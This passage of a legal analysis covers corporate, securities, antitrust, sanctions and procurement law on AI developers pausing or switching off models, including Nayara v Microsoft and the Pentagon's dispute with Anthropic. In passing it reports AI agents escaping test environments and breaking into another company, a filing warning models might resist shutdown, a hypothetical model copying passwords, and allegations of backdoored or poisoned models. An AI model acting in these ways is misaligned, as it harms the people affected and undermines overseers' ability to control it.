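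A shareholder who lost money because of a pause would face other obstacles. The loss falls on the company, so the claim normally belongs to the company, and the shareholder has to show why the board cannot be trusted to decide whether to bring it. Most Delaware companies have also adopted a charter provision that spares directors from paying damages for carelessness. The shareholder would therefore need evidence of disloyalty or bad faith, for example that a director had pushed for the pause to help a rival in which he held shares.

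Delaware law can penalise directors for letting a dangerous activity continue. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, shareholders have been able to sue directors who in bad faith fail to set up any system for monitoring serious risks, or who in bad faith ignore the warnings from an existing one. In *Marchand v Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no regular process for discussing food safety. Such claims rarely succeed, but a board that knew its AI agents had broken into another company and did nothing would be more exposed to them than one that paused training for two weeks.

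OpenAI and Anthropic have further protection because they are public benefit corporations, companies whose charters state a public purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance that purpose with shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects.

Anthropic's purpose concerns the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Directors who balance profit against this purpose meet their duties if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve. A temporary halt after a security breach would easily meet this standard.

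OpenAI's directors have even less reason to fear such a claim. When the company took its present form in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The non-profit foundation that controls the company also has a safety committee that can halt a release.

A Delaware public benefit corporation such as Anthropic keeps its status, and its duty to balance shareholders' interests with its mission, when it lists on a stock market. Delaware law therefore does not force it to choose between the two, although SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that a listing probably would. A listing does make it easier for shareholders to sue over how the company strikes that balance. In a private public benefit corporation, they need 2% of the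 shares between them, which would be $40bn at the $2tn valuation reported for Anthropic. In a listed one, they need 2% or shares worth $2m, whichever is less. The lower threshold also helps shareholders who think the company has paused too little.

### What a listed company has to disclose

A company selling shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which must describe the material risks of the investment. If the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, buyers can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The State of AI, an online publication, points out that Anthropic's warnings about AI therefore take on legal weight when they appear in a prospectus.

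Reuters saw Anthropic's confidential draft IPO filing in September 2026. About 80 of its 261 pages covered risks and 48 covered the business, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The public version, filed on 26 October, had 93 pages on risks out of 335. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words on risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing.

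CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic warned investors that its models might "resist shutdown" and that people might sue it over harm the models cause. Neither CBS News nor the other press accounts mention a warning about lawsuits over a pause. Their silence is weak evidence that such a long filing contains no such warning, but it fits Delaware law, under which a claim over harm is much easier to imagine than one over a pause.

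American courts have also held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed a claim to proceed that Facebook had described misuse of its users' data as only a possibility when it already knew of a large case. A developer whose agents have escaped a test environment should therefore disclose the escape along with the general risk. Anthropic cited the recent incidents in its filing.

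After listing, a company reports every quarter and must announce certain events within days. A paused training run is not one of those events, and the US Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, but half-truths do. If executives kept telling investors that a model would launch in October after they had halted its training, shareholders could sue when the truth came out and the share price fell. The suit would be over the misleading statement, so the company's best protection would be to announce the pause.

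OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A listed company could sometimes wait that long too, but if the news was material, its insiders could not trade its shares before the announcement.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

Competition law leaves a company largely free to pause on its own. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Neither applies to a company that decides independently to train fewer models, even if its rivals then make the same choice for their own reasons.

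An agreement among rivals to pause is riskier because it resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output, which American courts usually condemn without examining its effects. Article 101 expressly covers agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". The agreement might be illegal even if the companies had good intentions. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the Sherman Act does not allow companies to argue that competition itself is dangerous.

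Authorities have also acted against agreements to slow a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875m for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. A court might view a pause agreement between AI developers more favourably because it would hold back a danger rather than a safety improvement, but the agreement would still restrict technical development.

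The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. American courts generally weigh the benefits and harms of a genuine safety standard, such as a shared rule against testing hacking agents outside a sealed environment. An agreement not to train larger models for six months would be harder to defend. Even talks can be risky if rivals exchange training schedules and launch dates, or if one chief executive publicly offers to slow down if the others do.

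An example with invented figures shows how this could affect a developer. Pausing alone would cost it $500m: $100m for idle staff and machines, and $400m from customers moving to rivals. If every rival paused too, it would avoid the $400m loss. Suppose, however, that the customers of all the companies could together prove losses of $1bn. American law triples such damages to $3bn, and a single participant may have to pay the whole sum. The joint pause would then be cheaper for the developer than pausing alone only if the chance of losing in court were below about 13%. The true chance may be lower, because customers would struggle to prove losses from not having a model that was never built.

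### The call for coordinated pacing

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks at agreed levels of capability. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day, as Perez records. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies had already called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

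The proposals carry different legal risks. Anthropic committed on its own to admitting the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Admitting evaluators does not reduce what a company can sell. A checkpoint at which all the leading developers must stop until they pass a test is closer to a limit on output, and customers could argue that it protects the leaders from competition with one another. Anthropic had written in August that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for coordinated pacing, but it did not name any law that would have to change. In 2023 it had asked regulators for guidance on how far competition law allows AI companies to coordinate on safety.

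American law already has several routes to protection, none designed for AI:

- Companies may jointly lobby for a law that requires everyone to pause. The Sherman Act does not reach genuine lobbying, and companies that each obey such a law have not made an agreement.
- The Justice Department can state in a business review letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan. The letter does not bind customers, who could still sue.
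- Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies have a defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises for national defence. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.
- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act reduces damages for registered research ventures, but it generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research, which is what a pause would do.

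An informal request from officials would not give companies that paused together immunity from antitrust law. In *United States v Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known of and encouraged their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress. Companies also have less general guidance since the US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

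In Europe, an agreement is exempt from the prohibition if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. The companies would have to prove all four conditions. They could ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question, but its answer would not bind a court.

### Rivalry as the simpler explanation

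Fear of competitors explains the companies' recorded reluctance to pause better than fear of a lawsuit. Anthropic once promised to stop training powerful models if they became too capable for it to control. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and the explanation Axios quotes concerns what happens when one developer pauses and others do not. Financial pressure also discourages pausing. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* reports that Anthropic told investors it must divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, and that it has about $518bn in future computing commitments. OpenAI paused while preparing to sell shares to the public, which suggests that the prospect of shareholder lawsuits was not a strong deterrent.

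This view is probably right for a company acting alone. Delaware law protects the decision to pause, competition law does not apply to it, and neither company has cited legal risk as a reason to keep training. The view is less convincing for joint pauses, because the obvious remedy for rivalry is an agreement, and competition law makes agreements between rivals risky. Even so, there is little evidence that the law has deterred a joint pause. Anthropic's requests show that it saw a legal question, but they do not show that the companies had a joint pause ready and abandoned it on legal advice.

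The leading companies are best placed to agree on a pause, but they could also use an exemption to keep prices high or hold back smaller competitors. The Defense Production Act addresses this risk by requiring the attorney general to find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose.

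## Nayara v Microsoft and Europe's demand for uninterrupted cloud services

In July 2025 Microsoft stopped supplying email and cloud services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that the European Union had just sanctioned. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly affected internal work, but this stoppage affected a paying customer, and Nayara went to court within days. The services were ordinary office software, but a business that lost access to an AI model could sue on similar grounds. European governments fear that the US government could order American suppliers to cut them off too.

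### From sanctions to restored service

Nayara runs a refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat and more than 6,750 petrol stations, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). It owns about 8% of India's refining capacity, S&P Global reported. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns just under half of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU added Nayara to its list of sanctioned companies, which froze any assets Nayara had in the EU and prohibited making "economic resources" available to it.

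Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Staff could not use Outlook or Teams, and Nayara turned to the Indian company Rediff for a substitute, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara claimed that it could not access its own data despite having paid for its licences in full. It accused Microsoft of relying on a "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions and argued that neither American nor Indian law justified the suspension.

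Nayara petitioned the Delhi High Court under section 9 of India's Arbitration and Conciliation Act, which lets a court protect a party's position before or during an arbitration. According to the court's order of 28 July in *Nayara Energy Limited versus Microsoft Corporation (India) Pvt. Ltd* (2025), Nayara wanted Microsoft to continue the services under their contract, the Microsoft Business and Services Agreement, during the dispute. Nobody appeared for Microsoft that day. The judge granted no injunction. He ordered Nayara to notify Microsoft and set a hearing for two days later.

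Microsoft restored email, Teams and the other services just before that hearing, according to unnamed sources cited in Outlook Business' *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing*. On 30 July Nayara's lawyers accepted that they no longer needed an urgent order, but asked the court to continue with the main petition. The Delhi High Court declined to keep the petition pending, but allowed Nayara to file again and left "all rights and contentions" open. A week later the court added that Nayara could send Microsoft a list of grievances, which Microsoft would have to address.

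### What the court left undecided

Nayara later claimed that the court had disposed of the petition "in favour of Nayara Energy", and WorldECR repeated the claim in its headline, *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). None of the three orders supports this. The judge did not decide whether the contract allowed the suspension, whether EU law required it, or whether an Indian court should take any such requirement into account.

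If Microsoft had kept the services off, Nayara would have had to show three things to get an injunction: that it had an arguable case, that money could not repair the harm, and that refusing the injunction would hurt it more than granting it would hurt Microsoft. A refinery that cannot access its own data has a good argument on harm. Microsoft could have replied that Indian courts generally do not enforce a contract that a party is free to end. That reply would have depended on the agreement's termination terms, which the orders do not describe.

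Microsoft restored Nayara's services two days after the first hearing, which suggests that the petition had some effect. But the orders give no reason for the restoration. Microsoft also had a large Indian business to protect, and its lawyers may have changed their minds about what the sanctions required. The case therefore suggests, but does not prove, that a lawsuit can reverse a shutdown before any judge has ruled.

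### Obeying one country and answering to another

EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, and any other company for business it does wholly or partly there. Microsoft is American, but it has large subsidiaries and data centres in Europe, so it had reason to worry if any of them helped to serve Nayara. It is also arguable whether an email subscription is an "economic resource". Guessing wrong can be expensive, because EU countries must set the maximum fine for the most serious sanctions offences at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide turnover or €40m.

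Under the sanctions regulation, a company that withholds resources in the good-faith belief that the regulation requires it is not liable unless it was negligent. The regulation also prevents a sanctioned company from recovering on contracts that the sanctions have affected. These rules protect suppliers in European courts, but an Indian judge applying an Indian statute has no duty to follow them. Nayara sued Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, whose managers and assets were within the Delhi court's reach. If the court had ordered the subsidiary to continue the service, Microsoft might have had to choose between contempt of court in Delhi and a sanctions offence in Europe.

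A German telecoms company faced a similar conflict, but in that case the EU opposed the sanctions instead of imposing them. After the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cut off phone and internet services to Bank Melli Iran's German branch. An EU regulation known as the blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with those American sanctions. A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the contracts going until their ordinary notice periods ended.

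The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in 2021. It held that the blocking statute applies even if no American official has given the company an order, and that a termination in breach of the statute can be void. However, a national court also has to consider whether forcing the company to continue would cost it too much, and Telekom's parent earned about half its turnover in the United States. A supplier can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with the foreign law, and the court counted a failure to ask against the supplier.

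When sanctions restrict a supplier of office software, it can in practice get a licence from the authority that imposed them, hand the service over to a local company that they do not bind, or suspend the service more narrowly so that the customer can retrieve its data. These options work less well if the supplier is stopping an AI model because the model itself is dangerous. A licence does not make the model safer, and a local company would be running the same model. An injunction that kept the model running for one customer in one country would also leave the danger in place there, even if the developer had withdrawn the model everywhere else.

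### Microsoft's promise to European governments

Three months before the Nayara dispute, Microsoft promised its European customers that it would resist a cut-off. Its president, Brad Smith, announced five commitments in Brussels on 30 April 2025. Fortune reported that European officials worried President Trump might use American technology as leverage in a dispute over trade or Greenland. Smith called an order to suspend European operations "exceedingly unlikely", according to the Atlantic Council, the think tank that hosted the speech.

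Microsoft promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. It also put its European data centres under a board of only European nationals. If it lost in court, it would rely on continuity arrangements with European partners, Smith said in Chan (2025), *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*. Those arrangements include backup copies of Microsoft's code, stored in Switzerland, that the partners would have the legal right to use.

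An announcement is not normally enforceable, so Microsoft said it would write the promise into all its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. Smith told Technology Record, a magazine about Microsoft's business, that this would bind Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries. Binding the American parent matters because an American order would probably go to the parent, and the parent would also be the natural party to challenge it in an American court. A customer whose contract named only a European subsidiary could not easily force the parent to sue.

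The promise is narrower than a duty to keep services running. Microsoft must challenge an order in court, but it may comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the order. If Microsoft failed to sue, a government seeking damages would have to prove that a lawsuit would have kept the service running, which is hard to do. The plan Smith described does not extend the clause to private companies. It is also unclear whether an order against one customer, or against one AI model, counts as an order to suspend "cloud operations in Europe". In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

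The promise does not restrict Microsoft's own decision to switch off an AI system that it considers unsafe. But the announced wording covers orders from any government, with no exception for safety orders, so Microsoft's commitment to its customers could require it to challenge in court an order that it privately thought correct. The continuity arrangements could be a bigger problem than the lawsuit, because partners with a copy of the code might restart the software that the order was meant to stop.

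### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission doubts that suppliers' own assurances are enough. It argues in its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, that the special European versions of cloud services already on sale leave customers exposed to foreign laws and to disruption. By its figures, three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. "We want to be sure nobody has a kill switch," its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said, according to Brussels Signal's *EU moves to lock US tech giants out of sensitive cloud market* (2026).

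The act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". The table lists the conditions that concern interruptions, most of them from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

| Level | Can a foreign-controlled supplier qualify? | Main condition on interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No specific rule on suspension |
| 2 | Yes, with legal and technical safeguards | No foreign state or company can disrupt or degrade the service |
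| 3 | Only if the Commission has approved its home country | As level 2, and the home country has no power to compel a disruption |
| 4 | No | No foreign state or company has effective control over the software |

Every public body would have to buy services of at least level 1. Each member state would identify the activities that matter for public order, such as defence, policing and parts of energy and health care, and assign them to level 2, 3 or 4. A public body could depart from these rules if no adequate recognised service existed, if a recent tender had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much.

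Level 2 requires safeguards under which the "possibility of disruption of the service continuity" by a foreign state or company "is prevented". Suppliers would also have to block any remote feature in foreign software that could "materially tamper with or disrupt a device, system, or software". For level 3, the supplier's home country must have no legal means of forcing it to "degrade or disrupt service continuity". The United States would struggle to meet that condition because its sanctions and export-control laws can require a company to stop serving a customer. Brussels Signal describes the top two levels as closed to American firms in practice.

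These conditions would apply only to sales to the public sector, so a foreign supplier could still suspend a private customer as its contract allowed. Authorities could fine a supplier that broke the conditions, and customers could claim compensation for their losses.

The act also treats European and foreign sanctions differently. A level 2 supplier must not let a foreign owner make it comply with foreign sanctions, unless the sanctions are "legitimate" under EU or national law. A European ministry would be protected from the sort of cut-off Nayara suffered, while the EU's own sanctions would still apply.

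The proposal was not yet law in mid-July 2026, as this dispute over suppliers' powers intensified that summer. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* file shows that the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have an equal say over it. Laws of this kind commonly take more than a year to pass. Supporters of a tougher text have used Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 as an argument, PYMNTS reported, citing Euractiv.

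### Whether the rules leave room for a safety shutdown

The published proposal makes no exception for a shutdown on safety grounds, even though its level 2 conditions apply to foreign companies as well as foreign governments, and the foreign company may be the developer. An auditor checking a foreign-controlled supplier should look for evidence that it is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request to disrupt the service, and for confirmation that it has refused any such request.

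In an invented example, an American developer's European subsidiary runs a model for an interior ministry at level 2. At 2 a.m. the developer discovers that the model is copying passwords out of customers' systems. It withdraws the model in the United States within an hour but cannot do so in Europe, because the subsidiary has removed the developer's access in order to qualify. The developer can only send its evidence and ask the subsidiary to act. The subsidiary's managers must then decide whether to stop the model on their own authority or refuse a foreign request.

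They probably could stop it. The conditions restrict disruption by foreign states and companies, so they do not cover a European subsidiary acting on its own judgement. The ministry could also stop using the model, and the act does not prevent a European authority from ordering a shutdown. But they would all have to understand the evidence before acting, and the engineers who understood it best would be in the United States without access. The subsidiary's managers might also fear that the ministry would later say they had obeyed the parent company and claim compensation.

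The act would make some shutdowns less harmful by encouraging fallbacks. At levels 2 and 3, a supplier that depends on foreign software would need a plan for replacing it if the vendor fails or a foreign government restricts it, and auditors should ask whether the supplier has tested an alternative.

It is also uncertain how far the software conditions apply to AI. The assurance levels cover cloud computing services, which would often include a model that customers use through a cloud provider. But the proposal's definition of software, taken from an EU cybersecurity law, refers to computer code, and lawyers could disagree over whether a file of model weights is code.

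The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, shows how an exception might look. It covers terms about data that one company imposes on another, and presumes that a term is unfair if it lets the stronger party end the contract at unreasonably short notice, "except where there are serious grounds for so doing". A dangerous fault in an AI system would probably count as serious grounds. However, the rule concerns the fairness of contract terms and would not override the proposed act's conditions for public-sector suppliers.

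Copying that phrase into the new act would be risky, because a foreign government that wanted to cut off a European ministry could also call its reasons serious, as Washington did when it cited national security against Fable 5. A narrower exception could let the supplier stop a system immediately for a fixed period, such as 72 hours, if it sent its technical evidence to a European authority that could order the service restored. A political cut-off would then last at most three days unless the authority found a real danger, provided someone in Europe could still restart the system.

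## The Pentagon's objection to a supplier that can disable its AI

European governments fear that an American supplier could cut them off. In March 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) made the same complaint about Anthropic. It excluded the company from its supply chain, partly because it said Anthropic might disable its Claude models during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no way to do this, and the government's lawyers stopped pressing the argument. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results under different statutes.

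### The disagreement over permitted uses

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. Its usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for either use. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

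On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. This 1950 law lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal designations under two procurement statutes followed within days, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days.

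Anthropic could not leave at once, however. Hegseth said it would continue to serve the department for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition. The government was calling the company a security risk while demanding that it keep supplying its product. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic raised this contradiction in court. The government could reply that a sudden gap would be more dangerous than a few more months of Claude, but that argument is easier to make about an unreliable supplier than about a hostile one.

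### How the government's argument changed

The argument that Anthropic could disable Claude comes from a four-page memo of 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt its red lines had been crossed. He said the department would then be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He did not explain how Anthropic would reach a model running on military systems.

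The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California traced in detail how the government's account of the danger changed over the following months.

| Document | What Anthropic might do |
|---|---|
| Michael's memo, 2 March | Disable Claude or alter it during an operation; supply it with hidden biases or backdoors |
| Michael's declaration to the court, 17 March | "Alter or even shut off" the department's use of Claude before or during an operation |
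| Michael's next declaration, 24 March | Introduce harmful changes through model updates |
| Later briefs on the government's behalf | Secretly "poison" a new version before delivering it |

By the last stage, the government's lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They argued instead that the company was likely to deceive the department about what it was delivering. A supplier that openly suspends a model because it has found a fault is not deceiving the department, so this final argument has little to do with shutdown. The argument in the March memo does concern shutdown, and it would apply to any developer that kept a working off switch.

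### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Anthropic's head of public-sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy, said in a sworn declaration that after Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its contractors, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" that copy or see what users ask it. The copy does not change on its own, he said. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before the department decides whether to install it.

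Even the two disputed prohibitions were only contract terms. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the department's systems and could not see whether anyone had broken them. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores the risk of each request, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot interrupt the model.

In this arrangement, the department and its contractors operated the AI and controlled the off switch. Anthropic could refuse to supply the next version or claim that the department had lost its right to use the current one, but neither step would have stopped the copy already running. Ramasamy's employer had an obvious interest in the case, but the government offered no evidence to contradict him, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing.

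His account covers only national-security systems. Anthropic's public service has safeguards that can intervene during use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The company can also withdraw a model from its public service, as it did with Fable 5. The Commerce Department relied on that power in June, three months after the Department of War had called it a security risk.

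### Opposite results under two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had used two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her case concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Lin held that the statute targets covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing in public over contract terms.

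Lin found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" the access it would need to disable Claude. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The government's only remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust to the company's public criticism. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake about its technology if it had seen the memo in advance.

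Lin also thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act undermined the government's case, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. This is a good argument against the accusation of sabotage but a less persuasive one against a worry about reliability, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to a military that needs its product.

Lin did not require the department to use Claude. The government had appealed her temporary order, but both sides agreed to suspend that appeal until the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled on the other designation.

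The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

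On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The statute in that case, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Anthropic's motive made no difference, though Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that the company acted with "noble intentions", as quoted in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

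Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the department could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). This reasoning did not depend on Anthropic having a remote switch. He also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. In the California case, the evidence was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the operation, and that Amodei had then told the department he had no objection.

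The two courts' findings on control are compatible, because Anthropic has great influence over a model before delivery and none afterwards. But the department can look for a trained refusal by testing the model on the tasks it has in mind, while those tests would not show whether a supplier might one day use a remote switch. Lin gave weight to the department's testing, and the reported parts of the majority opinion do not explain why that testing was inadequate.

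Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk being labelled a national-security threat.

The majority's reading creates a problem for a developer that wants to keep an off switch for safety reasons. If a trained refusal counts as manipulation whatever its purpose, a remote switch that can stop the whole model probably does too. The Secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. But a developer with such a switch could not use Anthropic's best defence in California, which was that it could not shut Claude down. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

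Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (The Vanguard USA). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expected the full court to take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of defence contract work.

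### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so neither court had to decide what the Act allows. The Act's main compulsory power lets the president require a company to accept a contract he considers necessary for national defence and to perform it ahead of other work. The military routinely uses this power by marking purchases as "rated orders" under Commerce Department regulations. A company that can fill a rated order must normally accept it. If it refuses, the government can seek an injunction, and a wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

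The regulations generally let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that the two prohibitions were regular terms, since it had never sold Claude to the department without them. The government would have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract. It would have had a weaker case for making Anthropic retrain Claude to refuse less, because it would have been demanding a new product.

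The Act is more likely to stop a developer from withdrawing a model from the military alone than from all its customers. A developer that refused only the military while selling the same model to everyone else would have little defence. One that had withdrawn the model from everyone could argue that it no longer supplied the product, but any order it had accepted before the withdrawal would still bind it. The president also has a separate power to allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, which on its face is broad enough to keep a model in service.

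The developer could ask a court to rule that running a model it considers dangerous does not serve national defence, but judges rarely question the president's judgement on such matters. The government could therefore probably use the Act to force a developer to keep supplying a model for a time, although this use is untested. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

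The closest precedent is from April 2020, when President Trump invoked the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic. Families of workers who had died sued Tyson Foods, which argued that it had acted under federal direction. Federal appeals courts had to decide whether the cases belonged in federal court, and they found that officials had encouraged Tyson to stay open but had not ordered it to.

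### Protection for companies that obey

A company that puts a rated order first may have to break its promises to other customers. Section 707, a permanent part of the Act, protects the company from liability for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

Suppose a developer has enough computers to serve either a hospital group or the Pentagon, but not both, and a rated order requires it to serve the Pentagon. The hospitals lose $3m and sue. The developer has a defence if it can show that the order caused the shortage, but not if it left spare computers idle.

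Courts have read the protection generously in some respects. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned a judgment against the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas for delivering airliners late during the Vietnam War. The government had wanted military work done first, and the court excused the delays even though officials had often made their requests informally. But the protection is only a defence. In *Hercules v United States* (1996), makers of the herbicide Agent Orange asked the government to reimburse what they had paid to settle veterans' claims, and the Supreme Court held that section 707 gave them no right to reimbursement.

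Section 707 is not limited to contracts, so a developer ordered to keep a faulty model running might also invoke it against people the model injures, though how far it covers such claims is less settled. The Act offers immunity for keeping a system on under orders, but not for switching it off on the developer's own judgement. A developer under such an order would therefore have less to lose from leaving a dangerous model on, and could be prosecuted for stopping it.

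### Procurement clauses that limit suspension

The government can also write continuity of supply into its contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. That term governs what the department may do with a model but doesn't set how long the supplier has to provide it.

In March 2026, shortly after the designation, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the government, proposed a draft clause that goes further. It would require AI suppliers to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose, and the systems could not refuse work because of the supplier's own discretionary policies. Anthropic's only power over a deployed copy of Claude was to withdraw permission to use it, and an irrevocable licence would remove that power. The licence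 alone would not oblige a supplier to keep running a model on its own computers.

Older clauses come closer to such an obligation. Standard federal contracts require a supplier to keep performing while a dispute with the government is unresolved. In 2018 the GSA adopted a clause for commercial software under which a supplier may not unilaterally revoke or suspend the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the terms has to bring a claim and continue the service. These clauses allow a developer to negotiate a right to suspend a dangerous model, but without that right it may have to keep the model running during the dispute. The clauses do not automatically apply to every military purchase. Anthropic's $200m agreement with the department was of a type exempt from most procurement rules.

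### Who should hold the switch

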